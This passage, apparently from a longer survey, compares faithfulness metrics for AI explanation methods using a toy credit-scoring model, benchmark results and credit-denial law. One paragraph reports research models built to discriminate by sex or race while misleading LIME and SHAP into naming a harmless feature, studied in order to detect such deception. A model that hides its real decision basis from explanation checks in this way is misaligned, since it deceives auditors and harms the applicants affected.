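Infidelity's ranking of occlusion and Shapley values also reverses, depending on how many items are removed at once. When items are removed one at a time, occlusion has no error, because its values are the results of those removals. The Shapley values wrongly predict a fall of 0.3 for each document, so their average squared error is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06. When all three items are removed together, the score falls by 0.8. The Shapley values add up to 0.8, so they have no error, while the occlusion values add up to 0.2, for a squared error of 0.36. Faithfulness correlation moves from one end of its scale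 to the other when the removed sets grow from one feature to two.

This happens because the payslip and the tax return are redundant. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.6. To match all three removals, the two attributions would each have to be 0 and also add up to 0.6, which is impossible. Any attribution for this applicant must therefore get some removal wrong, and the metric's settings determine which mistakes count. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify the assumption behind such tests that different parts of the input contribute independently. They report that researchers rely on this assumption, but do not endorse it themselves. The bank's formula does not meet it, though a plain sum would.

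DeYoung and colleagues meant comprehensiveness to check whether the rationale includes every feature the prediction needed. But a score of 0, like an occlusion value of 0, does not show whether a payslip was irrelevant or another feature could substitute for it.

Yeh and colleagues proved that the method with the lowest infidelity depends on which features the metric removes. When the metric removes one feature at a time, occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity. When it removes all the features at once, every attribution that adds up to the full difference in score does equally well. Shapley values score best under a particular weighting of the possible sets of features, which in effect forces the attributions to add up to that difference. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, since one formula accounts for many existing methods and suggests new ones. But it makes the metric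 less suitable for neutral comparisons, because a team's choice of removals largely determines which method scores best.

Rankings also reverse on trained language models. DeYoung and colleagues scored words by gradients and by attention, the weights a network assigns to words as it processes a text. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five. Some margins were small. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, and sufficiency was 0.112 and 0.097. LIME beat both gradients and attention on both metrics in six of the seven datasets, so a method can be far enough ahead that it ranks first on either metric.

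### The reference value

A metric that removes features has to replace them with something, and Subhash and colleagues stress that the choice of replacement significantly affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for their two curves. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because adding pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and the classifier might label an oval patch as a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

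*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that these two metrics' rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on the replacement values. The same happens with the credit model. Suppose the bank replaces missing values with those of a typical applicant who has a payslip and nothing else, (1, 0, 0). "Removing" the payslip now leaves it in place. The deletion score becomes 0.77 for the Shapley values and 0.63 for occlusion, so occlusion now ranks first on deletion, and the insertion ranking reverses too. The Shapley values in this test were still calculated against an applicant who has nothing. Recalculated against the new reference, they would be (0, 0, 0.2), identical to occlusion. Part of the reversal therefore comes from testing the Shapley values with a different reference from the one used to calculate them.

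### One template for eight metrics

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines two metrics as rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations of the same model output in strictly opposite orders. One such pair is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often reversals occur.

They prove that no two of the metrics infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent. A single pair of explanations could not show this, because at least two of the three metrics would have to agree on which was better, so they use three explanations of a model with four yes-or-no features. The model's score is 20 when every feature is present, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first explanation consists of exactly these numbers and has the best infidelity,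 0 against 25.5 and 28. The second has the best sufficiency, 13 against 19 and 14. The third has the best comprehensiveness, 19 against 14 and 15. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals do not depend on erratic behaviour.

To find out where the metrics part ways, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite each one as a choice of three components:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs to set beside the original.
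- **Assessment:** what counts as a favourable response from the model to each altered input.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the assessments into one number.

For faithfulness correlation with sets of two, the comparisons are the three ways of removing two items from the applicant's file. The assessment pairs the actual fall in the score with the sum of the two items' attributions, and the aggregation is the correlation across these pairs. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form. They allowed a rewrite to change a metric's scores only by a shift or a positive rescaling, so that the rewritten metric ranks every pair of explanations as the original did.

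Three of the eight metrics are new here. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the fall in the score as more of the top-ranked features are altered. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, adds random noise to the top-ranked features, while PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, adds it to all the others. Both use the absolute change in the score, so a rise counts as much as a fall.

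| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual change, made negative | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Remove sets of a fixed size | Actual fall, paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | Fall in the score | Mean |
| AOPC | Alter growing sets of top features | Fall in the score | Mean |
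| PGI | Add noise to top features | Absolute change | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | Fall in the score, made negative | Mean |
| Insertion | Restore growing sets of top features | The score itself | Mean |
| PGU | Add noise to the other features | Absolute change, made negative | Mean |

Deletion also fits the template if the remaining score is negated. Shanklin and colleagues sort the eight metrics into three families. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the attributions match the changes in the score. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and PGI test whether disturbing the identified features changes the score. Sufficiency, insertion and PGU test whether the identified features alone can support the score.

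### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement. People may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do with fairness. They may share a concept that is too incomplete to measure without further detail. Or they may agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors. The three can occur together, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that incompleteness best explains the differences among the eight metrics.

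They start from the idea that accuracy needs a definite claim. A map, for example, is accurate or inaccurate about distances or borders. A rationale that names the payslip could mean that the score depends on the payslip, which is false for this applicant, or that the payslip is enough to earn most of the score, which is true. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second. An attribution of 0.3 could be a prediction about removing one document, a share of a total or just a place in a ranking. The requirement to be accurate leaves open which of these to test, so different metrics can make different claims precise without either being a faulty measurement of the other.

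Jacovi and Goldberg had already reached a similar view. In their first paper they found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. In a second, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the requirement "vague and incomplete". Their main example is a self-explaining model in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. By the usual standard the selected words are a faithful rationale, because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector might already have made the decision and encoded it in its selection, for instance by choosing words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews it was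 right about 69% of the time for one model, compared with 50% for random guessing. They point out that this shows only that the predictor could have used the positions, not that it did.

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy starts from how people interpret a rationale. Readers may see highlighted words as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything it needed, or as evidence, picked afterwards to support it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure that guarantees the words fit the second interpretation. The model first predicts from the full text, then a selector picks some words, and the selection is kept only if the model makes the same prediction from those words. If the bank approved everyone who scored at least 0.5, the clean record would fail this check. The payslip would pass as evidence for approval, though it would still be a poor summary of the applicant's file.

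Shanklin and colleagues agree that the right test of an explanation depends on the claim being tested, but they also want a reason for attributing that claim to the explanation. This seems necessary because readers can misunderstand what an explanation claims. If an applicant misreads her Shapley value of 0.3 as the amount her score would drop without her payslip, checking whether it drops by that amount is not a sensible test of Shapley values.

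How well does their argument hold up against the idea that the concept itself is contested? They reply that all eight metrics share one standard of accuracy, since each checks a claim against the model's scores. But they only admit metrics of that type. Under their conditions, an assessment may use nothing about the model except its scores for the original and altered inputs. This excludes tests that change or retrain the model, and any test that looks inside it. Suppose a programmer rewrites the bank's formula as

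s = 0.6·(x1 + x2 − x1·x2) + 0.2·x3

The new version gives every possible applicant the same score as before, although it no longer takes a maximum, so all eight metrics would give identical results for the two versions. Somebody who thinks a faithful explanation should describe the calculation would object to this. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their first paper, define faithfulness by the model's "true reasoning process", whereas Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour. This seems to be a dispute about the concept, which Shanklin and colleagues' template cannot settle. They limit their conclusion to metrics within the template's scope, and it is convincing for those metrics.

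The other rival explanation is that some metrics are just worse than others. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes to measure this with diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P( the metric ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

Calculating diagnosticity requires knowing in advance which explanation is more faithful. The study avoids this problem by using random explanations as the less faithful ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applies the same test to versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that take account of how important each word is. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Random guessing without ties would score 0.5. The metrics clearly vary in quality, and one that can't distinguish an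 explanation from random numbers is a poor choice for any purpose. But choosing between two sensible explanations is harder than rejecting a random one, and the metrics in the 2023 study still disagreed about how to rank the attribution methods.

Measurement error cannot explain why the rankings reverse in the credit example. The formula is known, the table uses every set of the stated size, and each altered input is a possible applicant, so every entry is exact. With large neural networks, error probably adds to the disagreement. Bhatt and colleagues sample only some of the possible sets and warn that their estimate may be inaccurate, and removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the reference value can be part of the claim in some settings and a source of error in others.

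### What a credit-denial notice settles

Shanklin and colleagues use American credit law to test whether a real use of explanations supplies the missing details. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B require a lender that turns down an application to tell the applicant the principal reasons. In its official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulator requires no particular number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

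The procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine comes from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the rejected applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They use Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk of default among the features, with the approved applicant's values in place of the zeros. With two features, the contribution of the first is

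E1 = ½·( [f(r1, r2) − f(a1, r2)] + [f(r1, a2) − f(a1, a2)] )

where f is the risk on a logarithmic scale, r marks the rejected applicant's values and a the approved applicant's. The notice then names the factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the bank's procedure contains a metric, though Nair and colleagues do not present it as one. Picking the k largest contributions always gives the same notice as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. That version replaces groups of factors with the approved applicant's values and correlates the resulting fall in risk with the share of the notice's reasons in each group. The procedure therefore implies a definition of a faithful notice, which Shanklin and colleagues can check against the law and its purposes.

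The notice lists reasons without amounts, so it is a rationale, and a metric such as infidelity would test numbers that the applicant never sees. The advice about four reasons narrows the choice of k, and that choice was enough to reverse two metrics in the credit example. The notice also has to name reasons that the applicant can understand, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure as grouping related features into understandable factors. Grouping can remove a conflict. If the bank treats the payslip and the tax return as a single factor, proof of income, the model becomes a plain sum, and occlusion and Shapley values both give 0.6 for proof of income and 0.2 for the clean record.

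But a group can be too vague to act on. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a factor for revolving credit, such as credit cards. If this factor makes a large contribution, the lender still can't tell whether to name high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. The paper also says that the reference applicant may be unsuitable even when the contributions add up exactly.

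Shanklin and colleagues think the setting helps in choosing the reference. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, so the comparison should be with someone who was approved. It is also supposed to help her improve her application, which favours a reference just above the pass mark over an ideal customer. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. This argument makes that choice harder to justify.

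The legal support is weaker than the argument from purpose. Shanklin and colleagues cite an example in the official interpretation that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But a second example in the same passage compares her with the average of all applicants, so the interpretation also permits a reference unrelated to approval. Nair and colleagues add a practical drawback of using the nearest point of approval, which is that the reference would differ between applicants and might be hard to explain to customers.

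The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the risk, but only in combination, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilization figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

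Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve on its own solves this case but fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both problems get a value of 0, like the payslip and the tax return under occlusion. The law requires the principal reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. They also leave the assessment and the aggregation for future work, so their case study examines only one of the three components.

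*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This would stop a lender from publishing only the metric on which its method scores best, but the lender would still have to decide whether the notice should mention utilization.

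## What benchmarks found, and why their rankings differ

A benchmark applies several explanation methods to the same trained models and scores the explanations with one or more metrics. The team running it chooses the models, data, methods, metrics and metric settings. The team averages the scores over many inputs, ranks the methods on each metric and usually combines the ranks. Any of these choices can change which method comes first.

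The credit model from the earlier sections, s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3, provides a very small benchmark. The table in the previous section compared Shapley values with occlusion for one applicant in eleven ways. Shapley values came first in seven comparisons and occlusion in four, for average ranks of 1.36 and 1.64. A team that tested only one feature at a time would have four comparisons, and occlusion would win three of them, with an average rank of 1.25 against 1.75.

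### What to put in place of a removed feature

Most faithfulness metrics remove features, so the team needs a reference value to replace them. The table below repeats two metrics for the applicant with a payslip, a tax return and a clean record, first with removed features set to 0, as before, and then with them set to 0.5.

| Metric | Features in the rationale | Shapley, 0 | Shapley, 0.5 | Occlusion, 0 | Occlusion, 0.5 |
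|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Top one | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | Top two | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | Top one | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| | Top two | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Every score halves, although the model and the explanations are the same. The two methods keep their order here, but a reader who saw a comprehensiveness of 0.3 in one paper and 0.6 in another would think the first explanation was worse.

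No applicant can have half a payslip either, so the score the formula returns for one has little to do with how the bank treats real people. The programmer's version from the previous section, s = 0.6·(x1 + x2 − x1·x2) + 0.2·x3, gives every possible applicant the same score as the original. But when both documents are set to 0.5, the original gives 0.5 and the programmer's version gives 0.65. The comprehensiveness of the Shapley values' top two features is therefore 0.3 under the original and 0.15 under the programmer's version, even though the two formulas differ only on inputs that no real applicant can have.

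Image benchmarks that alter pixels often can't show why a classifier's confidence drops. A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey resembles nothing in the training data. The classifier may have lost information it needed, or it may just be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of image.

*Back to the Baseline* tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and recalculated their deletion scores with 11 reference values, including black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed a great deal. The paper also proves that the order can change for a plain weighted sum. If one feature has weight 2 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 3, setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value, so the second matters more, by 3 to 2. Adding random noise to a feature moves the output in proportion to the weight alone,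 so the first matters more. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients are therefore among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the reference value is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best with uniform noise.

Insertion's rankings barely changed with the reference value, but that may not make them more dependable than deletion's. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. Insertion starts from an image that contains only the reference value, so it favours whichever method makes the image look normal soonest, and this may be why its rankings are stable. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, comes from images that are still fairly normal.

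A good reference value should erase information and leave a natural-looking input, but *Back to the Baseline* found a trade-off between the two among the usual choices. Filling the erased region with a realistic patch from an image generator can restore the information. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the snow with more snow, and the classifier's score will not fall. The paper proposes computing an image for each network that brings the activity in its last hidden layer close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but two networks in the same benchmark would have different reference values.

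For *DocXEval*, a benchmark on scanned forms, receipts and other documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) chose reference values by testing replacements for random parts of the input and keeping the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that any further loss of accuracy probably came from unnatural inputs. This is sensible, but a replacement can also have little effect on accuracy because it leaves information in place.

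How much does the choice matter for a whole ranking? Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, scored nine methods and three dummy explanations on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, filling gaps with black, white or two kinds of random value. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which without ties is

τ = (p − q) / (p + q)

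where p is the number of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order and q the number they put in opposite orders. Only one faithfulness metric, Selectivity, which removes whole patches, stayed above 0.85 for all combinations of fill values. For Pixel Flipping, another name for deletion, tau sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that the two rankings agreed on fewer than 60% of the pairs. Stassin and colleagues recommend running every faithfulness metric with several reference values.

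### Retraining the model after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate accuracy lost through missing information from accuracy lost through unfamiliar inputs. Its procedure is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher removes a method's highest-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on altered examples, the altered test inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. A large fall suggests that the method found information the task needs.

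But ROAR tests a different model from the one that the method explained. Suppose an explanation identifies the payslip as important for every applicant, and the researcher deletes all the payslips. If most applicants also supplied a tax return, the retrained model will learn to use that instead. Its accuracy will hardly change and the payslip will look unimportant, even if the original model relied on nothing else. The gaps left by deletion can also reveal the answer. For example, a network can learn to identify a bird from a bird-shaped hole in a picture, much as the positions of selected words revealed the answer in Jacovi and Goldberg's experiment.

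ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Testing nine methods at five levels of removal requires training 45 new networks for one architecture and one dataset, not counting repeat runs to average out chance.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, use less computation by changing the training only once, before the benchmark begins. They add masked and blurred images like those the metrics create, and some versions also include images altered to fool the model or use a loss function that discourages overconfidence. With the masked images and the new loss function, accuracy on masked bird photographs rose from 44.1% to 58.1%, while accuracy on intact ones fell from 76.6% to 73.9%. A bank that did this would learn which method best explains the retrained model. That would help its applicants only if the bank also used that model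 to decide on loans.

### The same metric from different software

Two teams may implement the same formula differently. Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, found 17 software packages that include evaluation metrics. Infidelity had the most implementations, so they used it to score three methods' explanations of one image of a handwritten digit, with the original code and three packages on their default settings. Lower infidelity scores are better.

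| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

The values for Integrated Gradients differ by a factor of about 20,000, which Le and colleagues attribute to differences in how the packages perturb the image by default. All four packages rank the three methods in the same order, but this result comes from a single image, and the gaps between the methods vary by package. GradientShap is close to the plain gradient and well behind Integrated Gradients in Captum, but close to Integrated Gradients in InterpretDL.

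Comparing scores across papers can be misleading. A reader who compared the plain gradient's 13.81 from a paper that used InterpretDL with Integrated Gradients' 5,735 from one that used Captum would rank the worst method far above the best. Le and colleagues advise researchers to compare scores only within one package and to publish the package's version and settings.

### How far metrics and images agree

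Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a statistic from psychology to find out whether such benchmarks are reliable at all. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the explanation methods, and calculated how well the judges agree:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed between images in how the methods rank (D_o) with the disagreement expected by chance (D_e). It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Gomez and Mouchère report that Tomsett and colleagues found the rankings highly inconsistent.

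Gomez and Mouchère repeated the exercise with twelve methods, eight metrics and five image collections, using 100 to 200 images from each collection. On photographs of cars, alpha was 0.61 for a metric that hides the regions an explanation calls unimportant, but only 0.07 for one that hides the important regions. Their combination of masked training images and a new loss function raised the lower value to 0.36 but reduced the higher one to 0.50. Averaged over all metrics and collections, it raised alpha by about 0.07.

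In one example of this greater agreement, they ranked four perturbation methods by deletion on bird photographs. RISE came first on about 60% of the images with ordinary training and on more than 80% with the modified training.

When a metric ranks explanation methods differently from image to image, its average ranking is a poor guide to how they will rank on the next image. The metric may still be sound, since different methods may be better for different images. A metric can also rank methods consistently but wrongly if it has the same error on every image.

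Other studies test whether metrics agree with each other. Stassin and colleagues compared 14 metrics on two networks trained on ImageNet and one trained on CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs. Among the faithfulness metrics, no pair had a statistically significant correlation in all three cases. The closest pair was the metric called faithfulness correlation and a similar one that takes features one by one, which correlated at 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks. Metrics for simpler criteria agreed much better. Two measures of how concentrated an explanation is had correlations between 0.94 and 1, and the maximum and average change under small perturbations had correlations between 0.88 and 1, so reporting both metrics in either pair adds little information.

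Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement among metrics. They applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models and eight document datasets, partly because earlier work, including Klein and colleagues' *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) and its LATEC benchmark, had reported that metrics disagreed. Several faithfulness metrics agreed strongly, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation. Sensitivity-N agreed with them moderately, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the others.

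The two studies' results are compatible. Stassin and colleagues compared only twelve average scores per metric, so a correlation had to be strong to count as significant. Saifullah and colleagues pooled results from many datasets and models, grouped the input into words and image patches, and used the same reference values for nearly all their removal metrics. Shared reference values remove one cause of disagreement, but they also make the agreement less independent, because a reference value that produces misleading inputs can bias all of those metrics in the same direction. Still, the document results show that reversals in ranking, which Shanklin and colleagues proved are possible between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, need not be frequent.

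Rankings can also differ between criteria. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* compares two networks that classify brain tumours, one of which was also trained to keep its heatmaps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The extra training raised the share of heatmaps whose brightest point lies inside the tumour from 27.2% to 36.0%. Of three faithfulness metrics, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third stayed at 0.57. A benchmark that ranked by location alone would therefore have placed the network with extra training clearly ahead. The experiment covers one dataset, one explanation method and one random seed, and the differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between groups of patients.

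### Testing the metrics themselves

One way to decide which metrics to drop when they disagree is to test them on explanations that should rank badly. Stassin and colleagues used three that don't depend on the network: random numbers, a filter that marks the edges in an image, and a fixed bright spot in the middle. No faithfulness metric ranked all three badly on every network and dataset. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity both ranked the random numbers well on one type of network, and a version of monotonicity ranked the bright spot first on one dataset and last on the other.

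The random map is the most damaging case because it contains no information about the model or the picture. A metric that rewards the central bright spot, however, could be working properly, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and the spot may well cover pixels that the network uses. The dummies also exposed a gap in another family of tests, which randomise the network and check whether the explanation changes. The random map passes these tests because it changes every time anyway.

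MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a metric by making minor changes that should not affect its results and disruptive changes that should. This can reveal whether a metric is noisy or insensitive, but not whether a steady and responsive metric is measuring faithfulness or something else.

Another approach is to damage real explanations by a known amount. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used curves that show how a feature's effect depends on its value. They added increasing noise to the curves, or shuffled each curve so that it kept the same effect sizes but assigned them to the wrong feature values. They tested six metrics, including their own. Infidelity failed to detect the shuffling, and two simplicity metrics scored damaged explanations better than intact ones. This is a failure for infidelity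 but not for the simplicity metrics, since a false explanation can be simple. However, a benchmark that averages simplicity with faithfulness may favour damaged explanations. As with the random explanations in the previous section, passing this test is only a minimum requirement for a metric.

A model with known logic allows a stricter test. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses generated data with two features and a model that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive. It compares a correct explanation, which names the first feature, with an incorrect one that names the second. PGI, the metric that adds noise to the top-ranked features, gave both explanations a score of zero until the noise was wide enough to push the first feature below zero. By then, many of the altered points no longer resembled the data. A researcher would have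 to know roughly what the answer should be to choose a suitable noise width.

Known logic settles whether a model uses a feature but, as the credit model showed, not always how much credit the feature deserves.

### What an average rank conceals

Saifullah and colleagues conclude that occlusion is the most faithful method for their document models and the most reliable overall. Their procedure is more careful than most. They average each metric's scores within a dataset, rank the methods for each combination of dataset and model, average these ranks and then test whether the differences could be due to chance. Many of the differences could be, and on monotonicity and infidelity all or nearly all of the 13 methods were statistically indistinguishable. Monotonicity scores were 0 most of the time, because a tiny wobble in the curve is enough to produce a 0. Without the significance tests, the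 average ranks would have shown a clear order from first to last.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. In the credit example, deletion scores of 0.47 and 0.53 are one rank apart, and so are faithfulness correlations of +1 and −1.

Rankings also depend on which methods are compared. Suppose method A beats method B on two of three metrics, so their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. Two more methods are then added. Both finish behind A and B on the first two metrics, and between B and A on the third. A now has ranks of 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B still has ranks of 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. B now ranks above A, although neither method's scores have changed.

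Some results depend on how much computing time a method gets. KernelSHAP, which the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study relied on most, did poorly in the document benchmark on almost everything except whether its attributions added up to the right total. Saifullah and colleagues gave it 200 samples per explanation, though a document can have hundreds or thousands of features. They say that this is too few for reliable Shapley values, and that using more would take too much computation. KernelSHAP's low rank is useful to somebody with the same computing limits, but it doesn't show that Shapley values themselves make poor explanations.

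Occlusion may also have had an advantage because it measures how the model's output changes when part of the document is removed, and most of the faithfulness metrics do the same with the same reference values. Yeh and colleagues had already proved that occlusion has the lowest possible infidelity when the metric removes one feature at a time. The document benchmark removes features in various groups, so the proof did not guarantee its result.

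Even the top-ranked methods may give incompatible explanations. The three that did best overall were occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention, which uses the network's own attention weights. Saifullah and colleagues asked which kind of input a document classifier relied on most. Raw attention ranked the image first, with up to 80% of the most important features coming from it. Occlusion also ranked the image first, but gave the text and layout a moderate role. Integrated Gradients ranked the text first. A developer checking whether the model needs the scanned image would get a different answer from Integrated Gradients than from the other two methods.

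### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Two recent proposals avoid removing features. Both start from the idea that a good explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do.

Rawal and colleagues' metric, AXE, takes the n features with the largest attributions for a case and finds the k most similar cases in the existing data on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the original case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. A good explanation leads to a correct prediction. The neighbours are all real cases, so the metric needs no reference value and creates no unnatural inputs.

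Assume the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5 and that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. For the applicant with every document, the payslip and the tax return tie for the highest Shapley value. Everyone with a payslip gets a loan, so her neighbours' outcomes predict her approval perfectly. Occlusion ranks the clean record first, but only three in four applicants with a clean record get a loan. AXE therefore ranks the Shapley values above occlusion when n is 1. When n is 2, both explanations give perfect predictions.

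Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that discriminate by sex or race but cause LIME or SHAP (a family of Shapley-value methods) to attribute their predictions to a harmless feature. They built ten such cases from three datasets on lending and criminal justice. AXE scored the accurate explanation above the false ones in all ten. PGI failed to do so in three cases, and PGU, its counterpart for unimportant features, failed in seven. Rawal and colleagues argue that PGI and PGU, like LIME and SHAP, rely on artificial inputs, so a model that misleads the explanation methods on such inputs can also mislead the metrics.

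This is a strong result for detecting that kind of deception, but the setting favoured AXE because each model's decisions on real cases depended on a single feature, and each explanation only had to name it. AXE is weaker when features are correlated. Suppose the bank's files record whether an applicant has a job, the model ignores this entry, and everyone with a job has a payslip. An explanation that named the job would predict approval perfectly and get a perfect score, even though the model never used that feature. Changing the entry would reveal the error, but AXE does not change inputs.

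AXE has its own settings, n and k, although Rawal and colleagues found broadly similar results for k from 1 to 9. Scores for single cases can be coarse. In their example of a diabetes prediction with five neighbours, LIME scored 0.6 and Integrated Gradients 0.8, a difference of one neighbour. AXE also ignores the size and sign of the attributions except as needed to pick the top features.

Selbæk and Hammer use the sizes of the feature effects. They turn an explanation method's results into a formula that adds up the effect of each feature, then measure how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. The score is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula accounts for. Some methods already supply a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows the model's average output when every case is given the same value for that feature. For SHAP and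 LIME, Selbæk and Hammer build the curve by averaging the attributions of cases with similar values. They fit only a constant that sets the overall level, so that fitting can't make up for a poor explanation.

For the credit model with eight equally common kinds of applicant, partial dependence gives

g = 0.15 + 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x3

This predicts 0.95 for the applicant with every document, whose actual score is 0.8. It is wrong by 0.15 for every kind of applicant, so its R² is 1 − 0.0225/0.0775, or 0.71. Selbæk and Hammer prove that no sum of separate feature effects can do better on average when the features are independent, as they are here. The other 29% of the variance comes from the way one document substitutes for the other.

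The limit doesn't hold when features are dependent, as they usually are in real data. On 13 real datasets, 48% of the results for methods other than partial dependence exceeded the limit. SHAP also led on these datasets, although partial dependence had been slightly ahead when features were independent. The conversion into curves might have helped SHAP, since averaging over similar cases can pick up the influence of related features. To check, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same averaging directly to the model's outputs, without using an explanation method. This did worse than every explanation method, so averaging alone is unlikely to have produced SHAP's lead.

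Averaging also removes the detail that makes an explanation specific to one person. The payslip's Shapley value is 0.3 for an applicant who also has a tax return and 0.6 for one who does not. The conversion replaces both with 0.45, and the Shapley formula becomes 0.45·x1 + 0.45·x2 + 0.2·x3, with an R² of 0.56. Occlusion gives the payslip 0 and 0.6 for the same two applicants. These average 0.3, so occlusion produces the same formula as partial dependence, with an R² of 0.71. The Shapley result also depends on the reference value. The Shapley values above compare each applicant with one who has nothing. Shapley values that compare each applicant with the bank's average applicants would also give an R² of 0.71.

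Selbæk and Hammer would not use the credit model to rank methods, because they exclude datasets made up mostly of yes-or-no features, where curves have little shape to compare. The model still illustrates that the new tests don't settle which method is better. AXE ranks the Shapley values above occlusion for the applicant with every document, and no other kind of applicant reverses that order. The formula test ranks occlusion higher. AXE checks whether the top features are enough to predict a decision, while the formula test checks whether average effects add up to the score. Both tests define what they measure more explicitly than many older metrics do, but a bank that ran both would still have no agreed winner.

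## Why a score does not say whether an explanation is good enough

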